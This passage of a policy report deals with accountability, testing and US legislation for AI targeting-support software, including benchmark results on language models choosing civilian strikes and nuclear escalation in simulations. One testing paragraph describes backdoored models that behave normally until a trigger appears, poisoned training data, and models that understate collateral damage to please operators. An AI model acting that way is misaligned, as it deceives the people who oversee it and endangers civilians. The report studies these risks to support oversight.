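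Prosecutors could also turn to command responsibility, which applies to a commander who had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish those crimes. At the ICC, the crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to control the subordinates properly. The doctrine is attractive to prosecutors because "should have known" is a lower standard than intent. But it requires a crime by a subordinate, and an officer who made an honest mistake did not commit one. The software does not count as a subordinate because it is not a person.

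**The developer** in this case is an engineer who trained the image classifier on too few pictures of ordinary pipes. The ICC can convict someone of aiding a crime only if they acted in order to facilitate it. Under the customary test that the ICTY used, it is enough that the person knew their work assisted a crime and that the work had a substantial effect on it. The engineer was careless at most, and again, somebody must have committed a crime for the engineer to assist. An engineer who learned that a unit was deliberately marking civilian homes, and kept tuning its software, could be liable under the ICTY's test.

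Even then, prosecutors would struggle to trace a fault to one person among dozens, perhaps years after the work was done. Klonowska observes in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* that legal debate has concentrated on soldiers and technology and overlooked the crucial role of AI engineers.

**The vendor** cannot be tried at the ICC, which tries only individuals. Its executives can be, under the same tests that apply to the engineer. Some countries prosecute companies under national law, and victims can try to sue. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) argues that privately designed systems increasingly shape decisions while formal responsibility stays with the soldiers who use them.

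If the plumber's family sued the vendor in the United States, they would face the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in Boyle v. United Technologies in 1988. It protects a maker of military equipment from claims over defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the maker warned the government of dangers that the maker knew about and the government did not. The vendor would be well protected if it had given the government the table of error rates, but not if it had hidden it. The family would need the contract and the test reports to find out, and the government could try to withhold both as secret.

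**The state** is the easiest to hold responsible in principle. It answers for the conduct of its armed forces, and nobody has to prove criminal intent. Article 91 of the Protocol adds a duty to pay compensation where the case demands it. The family would have to show a breach, and they have good arguments. The army lowered the threshold without adding a check, accepted duplicate evidence as confirmation, and bombed a house that it could have watched for another day. If it had taken every feasible precaution and still been wrong, there might be no breach.

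The main obstacle for victims and their families is finding a court that will hear their claim. Foreign courts generally grant a state immunity for the acts of its armed forces. The International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. US law bars negligence claims against the government that arise from combat. Payment therefore tends to depend on politics, and a government such as China's has considerably more influence in Washington than a victim's relatives would have. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese citizens, it paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and agreed to pay China $28 million for the building.

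### The responsibility gap

Everyone in the plumber's case contributed to four deaths, and perhaps nobody had the state of mind that a war crime requires. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026), which uses Gaza as its case study, calls the result an "accountability chasm". Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that international criminal law developed around human agents with intent, knowledge and control. Targeting software can split the control and the knowledge between different people.

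*Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) treats gaps in accountability for targeting mistakes as inevitable, with or without machines. The law deliberately spares soldiers who make honest mistakes. Michael Schmitt writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that a human analyst could do the same task as the software, though usually more slowly and less comprehensively.

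The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade supports the reply. The databases that planners used to check the target did not contain the embassy's correct location. The ICTY committee thought that the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought that holding senior leaders criminally responsible would be inappropriate, because another agency had given them wrong information. Nobody had used machine learning, and the outcome for individuals was much the same as in the plumber's case.

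Advisory software should leave a smaller gap in responsibility than autonomous weapons do, because an identifiable person approved each strike. But it divides the relevant knowledge among different people. In the hypothetical case, the engineers and perhaps the commander knew the error rates, while only the officer looked at the house. If her screen had shown that more than a third of houses with such scores were civilian, she might have refused to approve the strike. If she had approved it anyway, a prosecutor could have argued that she was reckless. An order to give approvers the error rates would close much of this gap without changing criminal law.

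Some lawyers would change the law to impose strict liability, which would punish people for harm without proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy would instead have judges adapt command responsibility and accessory liability. This is the better idea, since few people would think it fair to imprison an officer who did everything right. But judges have limited room to adapt these doctrines, because the Rome Statute requires them to interpret crimes strictly and both doctrines presuppose that somebody committed a crime.

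*Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War* (Cho, 2026) proposes a presumption that would shift the burden of producing evidence to people with superior responsibility. This has practical appeal because commanders control the records. But Article 67 of the Rome Statute gives defendants the right not to face any reversal of the burden of proof or any duty of rebuttal, so the ICC probably could not adopt the presumption without amending the statute. The presumption would be better suited to compensation claims, where nobody's liberty is at stake and a government that kept no records could reasonably lose.

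Unwilling investigators are an older obstacle to accountability, since armies mostly investigate their own strikes. The International Criminal Court can act when a state is unwilling or unable to investigate genuinely, but only if the court has jurisdiction, and the United States, Israel, Iran and Somalia are not members. Palestine is a member, so the court can investigate crimes in Gaza. In the United States, according to Hudson, no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after a strike causes grave civilian harm.

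### What an investigator would need

Geairon argues that without documentation and traceability it becomes hard to establish afterwards whether anyone met the requirements of proportionality and precaution. An ordinary strike file with a target folder, a legal opinion and a signature would not explain the plumber's death. An investigator would need:

- **The software as it was that day.** This means a saved copy of the model, its settings and the threshold, with the name of whoever last changed it and the reason. Later updates may make the original output impossible to reproduce. For a language model, the log must also contain the instructions and the answer, since the same question can produce different answers.
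- **The inputs and their origin**, including the date of each image and record. Without this, nobody could discover that the "second source" came from the same phone data as the score.
- **What the officer saw.** The log should preserve the screen as it appeared, any warnings, which files she opened and for how long. Two minutes with the drone video open is different from two minutes with only the summary.
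- **What people already knew about errors.** Test reports are useful against a commander only with proof that he received them, so the distribution list matters as much as the table.
- Video from after the strike, the damage assessment, and any corrections that analysts had filed elsewhere. In Minab, the analyst's 2019 note may be the most important document.

To establish that the commander knew his threshold was killing civilians, an investigator would have to compare records of many strikes above and below it, rather than a single one, along with recommendations that officers rejected. It would also be informative if an officer had rejected nothing in three months.

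Logs can be used to show that a file was open but not that anyone read it, and the evidence in them may clear people as easily as incriminate them. A unit can also delete the logs. An army could reduce that risk by automatically sending a copy to an office outside the chain of command and by freezing the relevant records as soon as someone alleges civilian harm. The vendor may or may not hold some of the evidence.

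### Inquiries and cases in 2025 and 2026

No court appears to have convicted anyone or awarded compensation in 2025 or 2026 in a case that centred on targeting software. The ICC's arrest warrants of November 2024 for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, mainly concern the deprivation of food, water and medicine in Gaza, and the court's public summary does not mention Lavender or Gospel. The court's prosecutors have begun to prepare for evidence involving such software. Rethinking SLIC's *The Easy Way Out* describes their draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes, which covers crimes that people commit or facilitate through digital technology, including AI.

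In 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to Israel's Unit 8200. This was a commercial sanction, and no court had found the company liable for a strike.

The Pentagon's Minab inquiry is the closest thing to a test case. According to early internal findings recounted by Gbele, the technology had not caused the mistake, which was a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime." By September, officials were listing overreliance on AI among the causes.

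Neither description establishes who was responsible. "Human error" could mean that a tired officer missed a warning, an agency left a correction in the wrong system, or a commander allowed too little time for checks, and the law treats these cases differently. What the people involved knew also matters, because the UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The answers are probably in the Pentagon's unpublished report and in Maven's logs, if the military kept them.

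## How advisory systems are tested and what the tests miss

Commanders, lawyers and investigators need to know how often targeting software is wrong. They are supposed to learn this from test and evaluation, which measures whether a system performs as required in development and in realistic operational conditions. But there are several ways to measure mistakes, and a system can look excellent by one measure and dangerous by another.

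### What "90 percent accurate" can mean

Four measures matter most for software that marks people or objects as targets:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of real targets that the system marks.
- *Specificity* is the share of everyone or everything else that it correctly leaves unmarked.
- *Precision* is the share of marked people or objects that really are targets.
- *Calibration* is how closely the system's scores match actual frequencies. With good calibration, about 80 of every 100 people who score 80 percent are targets.

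An officer who approves strikes sees only the marked cases, so precision is the measure she needs most. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of real targets in the population:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a hypothetical territory of 1,000,000 adults, 2 percent, or 20,000, are fighters. A system with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity marks 18,000 of the fighters and 1 percent of the 980,000 other adults, or 9,800 people. Its precision is 65 percent. More than a third of the 27,800 people it marks are not fighters, even though it wrongly marks only one non-fighter in a hundred.

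If only 0.5 percent of the adults are fighters, the same system marks 4,500 fighters and 9,950 other people, and precision falls to 31 percent. An army could cause this drop by moving the software from a combat zone to a quieter province, or by winning, which would leave fewer fighters to find.

Calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose the scores were well calibrated when 2 percent of adults were fighters. If the share falls to 0.5 percent and fighters and non-fighters behave as before, only about half of the people who score 80 percent will be fighters.

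A claim that such a system is "90 percent accurate" could therefore describe very different lists. In the territory where 2 percent of adults are fighters, each of these systems finds 18,000 of them:

| What is 90 percent | Non-fighters marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and precision | 2,000 | 90% |
| Sensitivity only, with 99% specificity | 9,800 | 65% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 98,000 | 16% |

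"Accuracy" can also mean the share of all people whom the system classifies correctly. That figure is nearly useless when targets are rare. The system with 99 percent specificity would classify 98.8 percent of people correctly, but a system that marked nobody as a target would classify 98 percent correctly.

The 90 percent reported for Lavender was precision, since Israeli staff had checked a sample of the people it had marked. The 60 percent reported for Maven could be precision, sensitivity or something else.

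High precision is hard to achieve and to prove. To reach 95 percent precision in the first case without missing more fighters, the system could wrongly mark only about one in 1,000 non-fighters (a specificity of about 99.9 percent). To confirm this, testers would need to test it on data from thousands of known civilians. Even if it marked none of 3,000 civilians as fighters, the testers could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate was below about one in 1,000.

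### Why mistakes are hard to count

Testers need to know the correct answers to grade the software's answers. After a strike, the evidence may be under rubble or in enemy territory, and the attacking force may assume that any man it killed was a fighter. The US military and a survivor of the 2019 attack near Barisha still disagree about who was in the vehicle that Maven detected.

Even a perfect investigation of every strike would measure only precision. Fighters whom the software missed do not appear in strike records, and investigators may never check the targets that officers rejected. To estimate sensitivity, an army needs a list of known fighters that the software did not use, perhaps one drawn from captured documents.

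If testers treat past targeting decisions as the right answers, they reward the software for repeating old mistakes. Suppose analysts labelled 100 buildings as military and were wrong about ten. A model that repeats all 100 labels scores 100 percent, while a better model that rejects the ten mistakes scores 90 percent. If the army then bombs one of the ten and records it as a confirmed military site, the next model trained on those records will learn the same mistake.

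Enemies also adapt. Fighters who learn that changing phones raises their scores will stop doing it, while civilians fleeing the bombing may change phones and addresses more often. Sensitivity and specificity then both fall, even though the software has not changed.

An enemy can also interfere with the software directly. IAPS lists corrupted training data, false sensor readings, and tampering that makes a model behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find the trigger, because the tampered model performs well on them. Models can also fail without enemy interference. One might learn to favour low-value targets that are easy to confirm, or understate a collateral damage estimate because operators seem to want a low one. IAPS notes that researchers have seen such failures in experiments with advanced models, but there is little public evidence on how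 often they occur in military systems.

Testers learn little from clean, current data about how software performs on old records like the one for the school in Minab. To find out, they would have to vary the age of the records and measure how quickly performance declined. They would also have to remove whole sources to reproduce gaps like the one in the depot case, where nobody had connected the health ministry's notices.

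Each test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. If a vendor updates its model monthly and a full trial takes three months, the army will be using a version that hasn't been through a full trial. A lower threshold, a new data feed or different instructions to a language model can change the results as much as a new model can.

Parts that pass their tests separately may still fail when combined. Suppose a targeting process has five steps, and each preserves a crucial fact, such as a new door in a depot's east wall, 95 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, the fact reaches the commander about 77 percent of the time.

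Testers cannot work out how well a targeting cell performs by adding the software's score to the officers' scores, because people sometimes rely on the software's advice too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion).

### A trial of the whole team

A better trial would test a complete targeting cell, including its analysts, lawyer and commander, with the same screens and shifts it would have in a war. Testers could build the test cases from a past campaign in which independent investigators have since established what was at each site. The participants must not already know those sites, and the software's training data must not include them.

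The testers would randomly assign cases to cells that work without the software, with the software, or with the software and a separate analyst who looks for reasons not to strike. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the software helped. Each cell would work some shifts with 20 cases and others with 200, because a check that works with 20 cases may fail with 200.

Among the ordinary cases, the testers would plant errors whose correct answers they knew:

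- a school that the database still lists as a barracks, with a recent image available to anyone who asks for it
- a "second source" that repeats the first one's data
- a low collateral damage estimate for a building that has since filled with displaced families
- an old record about which the software gives no warning, to find out whether staff treat silence as approval

They would also include correct recommendations with unimpressive evidence. Otherwise a cell could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

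The planted errors would have to be rare, because people who expect one in every third case will check much more carefully than they would in a war. Airport security services face the same problem when they add fake images of weapons to baggage scans to keep screeners alert. Armies should plant errors only in exercises, where nobody can launch a real strike on a false target.

The main results would be the share of planted errors each cell caught, the share of real targets it wrongly rejected, and the number of protected sites it approved per shift, since a cell with a lower error rate can still approve more protected sites if it reviews more targets. Testers should also record which evidence people opened before deciding, and compare each collateral damage estimate with the number of people who were in the building.

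Such a trial would take a long time. If a cell caught 45 of 60 planted errors, its measured catch rate would be 75 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63 to 84 percent. If the errors made up 3 percent of the cases, the cell would have to review 2,000 cases to encounter 60 errors, which would take 50 shifts at 40 cases per shift.

An army could not repeat this test for every update. It could instead have software run a standard set of cases overnight, and repeat the test with the full cell after a major change to the model, the data or the way people use the system. The army would have to keep the overnight cases secret and change them regularly, or developers would tune their models to pass them.

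IAPS recommends similar tests in simulated "military ranges" under time pressure and in situations where a conflict might escalate. Even a good trial would leave some doubt, because participants know that nobody will die and testers can plant only the errors they have thought of.

### Language models in simulated wars

Most public tests of language models for military decisions put a model in an invented conflict and record what it chooses.

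In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each of 90 simulations, a single model played all six unnamed countries in a 14-turn air conflict. On each turn, a country could choose up to three of 30 actions. Fifteen of the 30 were strikes, five each on military, civilian and dual-use targets. Dual-use targets, such as ports and power stations, serve both soldiers and civilians, and attacking them may or may not be lawful.

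Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks on similar places. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area, with a hospital at 210. Each model played 30 simulations, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
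| Simulations with any civilian strike | About 67% | About 33% | About 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Llama was significantly more likely than either of the other two models to strike a civilian target at least once. Only Llama and Gemini differed significantly in the number of civilian strikes, and there were no significant differences in dual-use strikes. All three models accepted more civilian harm as the conflict went on, which matters for a planning tool that revises its advice over days of fighting.

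The evidence of regional bias was weak. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini chose 1.82 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe, while Llama chose 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe. Most other regional differences, including all those in civilian strikes, could have been due to chance. With only ten simulations per model in each region, the benchmark could easily have missed a moderate bias.

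These scores are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to how often a real planning tool would recommend a war crime. Six countries taking three actions over 14 turns make up to 252 choices per simulation, so civilian strikes were a little over 1 percent of Llama's possible actions. Random choices would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per simulation. Even a low rate is serious, though, because a staff officer who proposed bombing a refugee camp once would lose the job. Drinkall acknowledges that offering the models so many strike options may have encouraged aggression, and the benchmark has no human players for comparison. All three models are also old now.

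A more basic limitation is that the civilian options had names like "refugee camp" and "civilian hospital". The benchmark therefore tests whether a model will choose a target it knows is civilian, but not whether it notices that a supposed barracks has become a school. Missing that kind of change was the mistake that mattered in Minab. An experiment by Mavi and colleagues, which Drinkall describes, has the same limitation because it gave models openly unlawful targeting orders and counted refusals.

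Newer tests cover more situations. *WARBENCH* (March 2026) compares nine models on 136 tactical scenarios drawn from wars since 1945. It examines whether the models comply with the law of war and how they perform when information is missing or when developers compress them to run on smaller hardware. Missing information and compression both strongly affected reliability, as did whether a model reasoned explicitly before answering. The compression results are especially relevant to armies because a unit in the field may have to run a smaller version than the one that passed the test at headquarters.

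*AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude in simulated nuclear crises and scored their actions on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is strategic nuclear war. The models readily made nuclear threats and were often willing to use tactical weapons, though they used them less often than they threatened to. Claude never went above 850. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, but only because the simulation randomly escalated its choices of 725 and 950. No model made even a symbolic concession when losing.

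*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) adds scenarios on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Both nuclear tests are more relevant to advice for national leaders than to target lists. They would also be relevant to a tool that proposes whole campaigns, because a plan can start a larger war even if every target in it is lawful.

None of these benchmarks measures what officers do with the advice. They could serve as a first screen before a 50-shift trial, to reject a model that repeatedly recommends hospitals as targets.

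### Whether targeting software needs a weapons review

Before a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" enters service, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether that phrase covers software that only recommends targets.

One argument for including decision-support systems is that "weapon" would have been enough if the drafters had wanted to cover only things that kill. "Means" can include the equipment an army uses to carry out attacks, and "method" can include how it carries them out. An army that replaces a few dozen researched targets a year with a scored list of 37,000 people has arguably adopted a new method, even if it drops the same bombs. IAPS wants the Pentagon to review all decision-support systems as a "means or method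 of warfare". The ICRC would include those that influence how forces use weapons.

The argument against reviewing advisory systems as weapons is that a recommendation injures nobody. Armies have never sent maps, radios or staff manuals for weapons review, though all of them affect attacks. Article 36 also requires states to determine whether the law would prohibit using what they review, and a ranked list can hardly be unlawful in itself. The legality of an attack depends on what the commander knows and decides about the particular target, and the duty to take precautions already governs that. Reviewing every program that affects targeting could also occupy the few lawyers qualified to examine actual weapons.

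The case for review is stronger where software nominates targets or estimates civilian harm, because its normal output goes into the legal judgement. Such software can identify a house as a probable weapons store, which a map does not do. The worry about maps and radios is a good reason to limit reviews to these two functions of software.

A legal review would mainly set conditions on a system's use and would rarely ban it. In the invented territory, lawyers could conclude that a list with 31 percent precision must never be the sole basis for an attack, and that lowering the threshold or moving the system to another region requires a new review. They would need error rates from testers to reach these conclusions, so a legal review cannot replace a technical test.

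The United States is not a party to the Protocol, so the Pentagon could review targeting software voluntarily, but it can also argue that its own weapons policy does not require a review.

### The Pentagon's assessment framework

Directive 3000.09 sets testing requirements for weapons. For AI more generally, section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a team from across the department to assess and oversee AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the team must write a department-wide framework with performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and a way to check compliance with the department's ethical principles.

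The advocacy group ARI, which helped keep the section in the final law, says the framework must cover models already in use as well as future ones. The level of assessment is supposed to depend on the risk of each use. This is the right approach for targeting, since the same language model might summarise a travel policy in one office and rank missile batteries in another. But the framework will help only if it classes target nomination as high-risk and requires testing the people using the model as well as the model itself. After the Iran war began, IAPS described the framework as still to come and called for more money for testing in the meantime.

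A separate provision, section 6603, requires testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence agencies. It could matter as much, because agencies such as the Defense Intelligence Agency supply the records that targeting software uses.

The Pentagon has few people to do this work. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counts 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February. It finds that the chief digital and AI office, which oversees responsible use, has problems with staffing and with coordination across the department. That month the responsible-AI staff had filled only three of ten authorised positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The armed services do much of their own testing, but three people can hardly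 check that it is done well.

### Cuts to the operational test office

The Pentagon also has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 after a series of scandals over poor testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that the law did not require or that others duplicated, and said this would save more than $300 million a year.

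The office's authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, according to an August 2026 letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The number has since recovered a little, as the positions listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 45 in January 2026. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025.

GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with too much work and without the expertise to oversee some programs. For about two months, they also had no access to a contractor's central store of test data. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

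The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), while a Senate committee's bill would give the office new duties to test military AI. In the 2026 act, Congress had already required the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. As of 15 November, the date of the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft spending bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), Congress had not settled the 2027 amount.

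More money would not guarantee that the office reviewed targeting software, because a program has to be on its oversight list. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the list included only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programs in February 2026.

The public can also see less of the office's work, because by the end of July 2026 the office had taken all of its unclassified annual reports off its website. Lawmakers have asked Hegseth to explain the removal, according to Terrill (2026) in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Without those reports, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a system passed a demanding test or was never tested.

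Some of the needed changes have more to do with test methods than with money. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on the Pentagon's test policies, including earlier involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing and continuous feedback from users. These practices would suit software that changes every month. The department agreed fully with seven of the recommendations and partly with five, but according to the August letter it had not yet acted on any of them.

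### The proposal to deploy models within 30 days

Some members of the House want new models to reach the military faster. Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a framework for deploying AI systems within 30 days of their public release.

Thirty days is only an objective, and the department would not have to deploy a model it found unsuitable. The framework must include security tests and a register of each system's versions and performance, and it must comply with all existing requirements for test and evaluation. It covers only "enterprise" platforms, which are centrally managed and serve several parts of the department, and excludes those built for a single program or mission.

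It is unclear which side of that line Maven falls on. It looks like an enterprise platform because many commands share it, but one could also call targeting its mission. Even if Maven is outside the framework, a model approved for general office work could later become part of a targeting process through a data connection. The army would then need to test the model again for targeting, because the first approval may have covered little more than security.

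Drinkall's results suggest that replacing one model with another can change how much civilian harm a planning tool's recommendations allow, so an army should not treat the replacement as a routine software update. A 30-day goal is reasonable for a model that drafts emails. It could also work for a targeting tool if the army already had good test cases and brought in a full cell before anyone used the new model on real targets. Delay also has risks, since a newer model may make fewer mistakes.

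The bill would also require the department to measure how long it takes to evaluate and deploy each system, and to report to Congress every year on its progress towards the 30-day target. It sets no comparable target for error rates. Officials would have a reason to shorten the tests, because they would have to account for their speed but not for their mistakes.

The proposal was not yet law on 15 October. By then the full House had passed its defense authorization bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

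## Proposals to extend the rules

The House defense bill with the 30-day deployment goal would also bring targeting software under the weapons policy. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft would give the Secretary of Defense one year from enactment to revise Directive 3000.09 and write or revise any other policies needed. The new rules would have to cover not only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, as the directive does now, but also AI-enabled systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions on the use of force. The draft lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendation as examples.

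The measure would cover nearly all the software in the case of the depot beside the clinic, except perhaps the collateral damage tool, which may be a plain formula with no AI. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the measure would be a "big change". Clark said planners now ask software what to attack and what to attack it with, as well as how to carry out a strike they have already chosen.

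### What the House text requires

The House text would first require the Pentagon to sort systems into categories, using criteria such as mission, autonomy, human involvement and "operational consequence". A tool that does not fire weapons could then fall into a category with strict requirements because its mistakes can kill people, whereas the present directive categorizes systems mainly by whether a person selects the target.

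The Pentagon would then set requirements for approval, validation, oversight and permitted use for each category. It would also set rules for operator intervention, auditability and traceability, and for testing and training in proportion to the risk. The policy would have to include procedures for fielding a system quickly after a material change to its software, model, data or surroundings. It would also have to include safeguards for systems in temporary use and a timetable for re-examining systems already approved.

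An audit or a periodic review might have caught the gaps in the depot case's data. But the draft leaves almost all the substance to the Pentagon. Many of the requirements need only be "appropriate", and those on override mechanisms must be "realistic and combat-effective". The section sets no maximum error rate or minimum time for human review and names no official who must approve a tool, so a Secretary could comply by writing down current practice and dividing it into categories.

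Congress would mainly gain information. The Pentagon would have to give it a progress report after 180 days, a briefing once the policy was finished, and then a report at least every six months until the end of 2032. In those six-monthly reports, the department would list the systems and uses reviewed and state whether it had approved, restricted or suspended each one or sent it for further review. A committee could then ask, for example, why a tool with a known problem was still in use.

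Under the section, the Pentagon also need not suspend or end any current operation, activity or program while it writes the policy. The Maven Smart System could therefore keep running that year, even during a war. Once the policy is finished, it could restrict tools already in service, but the section sets no date by which those tools must meet the new standards. The Pentagon could therefore apply the standards to new purchases first and leave Maven for later.

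Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes the version that went to the full House in July, in which the provision had become section 1524. It credits Representative Sara Jacobs with the measure and lists human responsibility among the subjects the revised policy must cover.

### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee would write more of the duties into law. Its text largely follows a bill from Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text also borrows from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his contribution.

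| | House | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | AI intended to support, recommend or materially influence decisions on force | Military AI used in targeting, alongside autonomous weapons |
| Human role | Rules on intervention and override, which the Pentagon would write | People must be able to supervise the system, intervene and stop it |
| Records | "Appropriate" auditability and traceability | Records of target selection data and logic |
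| Failures | A separate program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Testing | In proportion to risk and consequence | Realistic tests against adaptive enemies, under the operational test office |

The Senate's record-keeping requirement is the more useful of the two. Under it, an investigator could have found the classifier's threshold, the phone scores and the date of the building data after the depot strike. The requirement could have helped the people in the clinic that night only if somebody had already examined records of earlier strikes and noticed a pattern.

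Recording near misses is also a good idea. Otherwise, if an officer refuses a strike because a supposed barracks looks like a school, the software's mistake would be forgotten once the mission was cancelled. But the repository might not include the depot strike, because an engineer could reasonably report that the software had worked as designed. Just Security notes that few of the Senate proposals specifically require anyone to monitor or report civilian harm.

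The duty of supervision centres on "ultimate human responsibility", which the committee defines as the ability to supervise, intervene in or end the system's use of force, ensure compliance with the law, and understand the weapon's operational context. Operators would also have to train in questioning and overriding the system's output. These requirements do not specify how much time or evidence a person needs before approving a strike. The commander in the depot case could have stopped the strike at any moment but had no reason to do so.

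### Whether the Senate text covers advice

The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), Senator Kelly's bill in the U.S. Senate, would apply a duty to preserve human responsibility to any "artificial intelligence capability" the Pentagon develops, acquires or operates, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. Just Security describes the bill's central section as covering "military AI used in targeting", which would include Maven. The duty also makes sense for software that only advises, because its designers can make a target list easier or harder to question.

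The Coons–Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, also covers both AI capabilities and autonomous weapons. Reviewers would have to verify that a design lets analysts, as well as commanders and operators, exercise judgement over the use of force. Analysts don't usually fire weapons, so the drafters probably had headquarters software in mind.

But the bill also exempts autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", the same phrase that keeps targeting software out of Directive 3000.09. Read literally, the exemption contradicts itself, because it appears in a list of "categories of autonomous weapon systems". A tool for ranking targets is arguably an AI capability rather than an autonomous system, and so not exempt, but a program office could cite the directive to argue that it is exempt.

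Other parts of the bill also suit weapons better than systems that give advice. Reviewers must check that a system completes its engagements within the intended time and area, a requirement that means little for a ranked list of targets. The bill assigns weapons to one of two levels according to the danger to human life if they fail. An AI capability reaches the higher level if it uses certain protected personal or medical data, or if its failure would severely affect its mission. A payroll program could therefore qualify because of the data it holds, while a tool that estimates civilian deaths would not clearly qualify. For AI, the only extra duty at the higher level is a privacy assessment.

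The Senate committee's text probably covers software that recommends targets, but an official could reasonably argue that it doesn't. The House text is much clearer on this point.

Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, shows how easily a drafter can miss this software. It covers AI that creates, prioritises or recommends targets, but only if the AI is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. Just Security considers its testing rules the most comprehensive in the Senate bills, since they require trials with a realistic civilian presence, but none of these rules would apply to a stand-alone tool in the depot commander's headquarters.

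### What became of the two texts

The House committee approved its bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The Senate committee approved its own version the same month by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). The full House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

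The Senate bill then stalled. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that on 14 July a motion to end debate on taking up the bill received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Later that month, leaders tried again to bring it up. The full Senate had still not voted on the committee's text when Cooper and Burke compared the two bills in October.

Neither the House nor the Senate provisions on targeting software appear to have become law by early December 2026. On 17 November, a former congressman was still urging lawmakers to pass the authorization act, without provisions that he thought would harm the AI chip industry (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a spending bill summary from about the same time, cites the act by its Senate bill number.

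They could still do so. Negotiators from the two chambers usually agree on a compromise that passes in December or January, and in some past years they have worked from a Senate committee text that never reached a vote. If no compromise passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both bills lapse and the next Congress must start again.

Which provisions they combine matters as much as whether they act. Combining the House's definition of the software with the Senate's duties on records and testing would make a fairly strong law. Combining the Senate's uncertain coverage with the House's "appropriate" requirements would change very little.

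### Amending the directive

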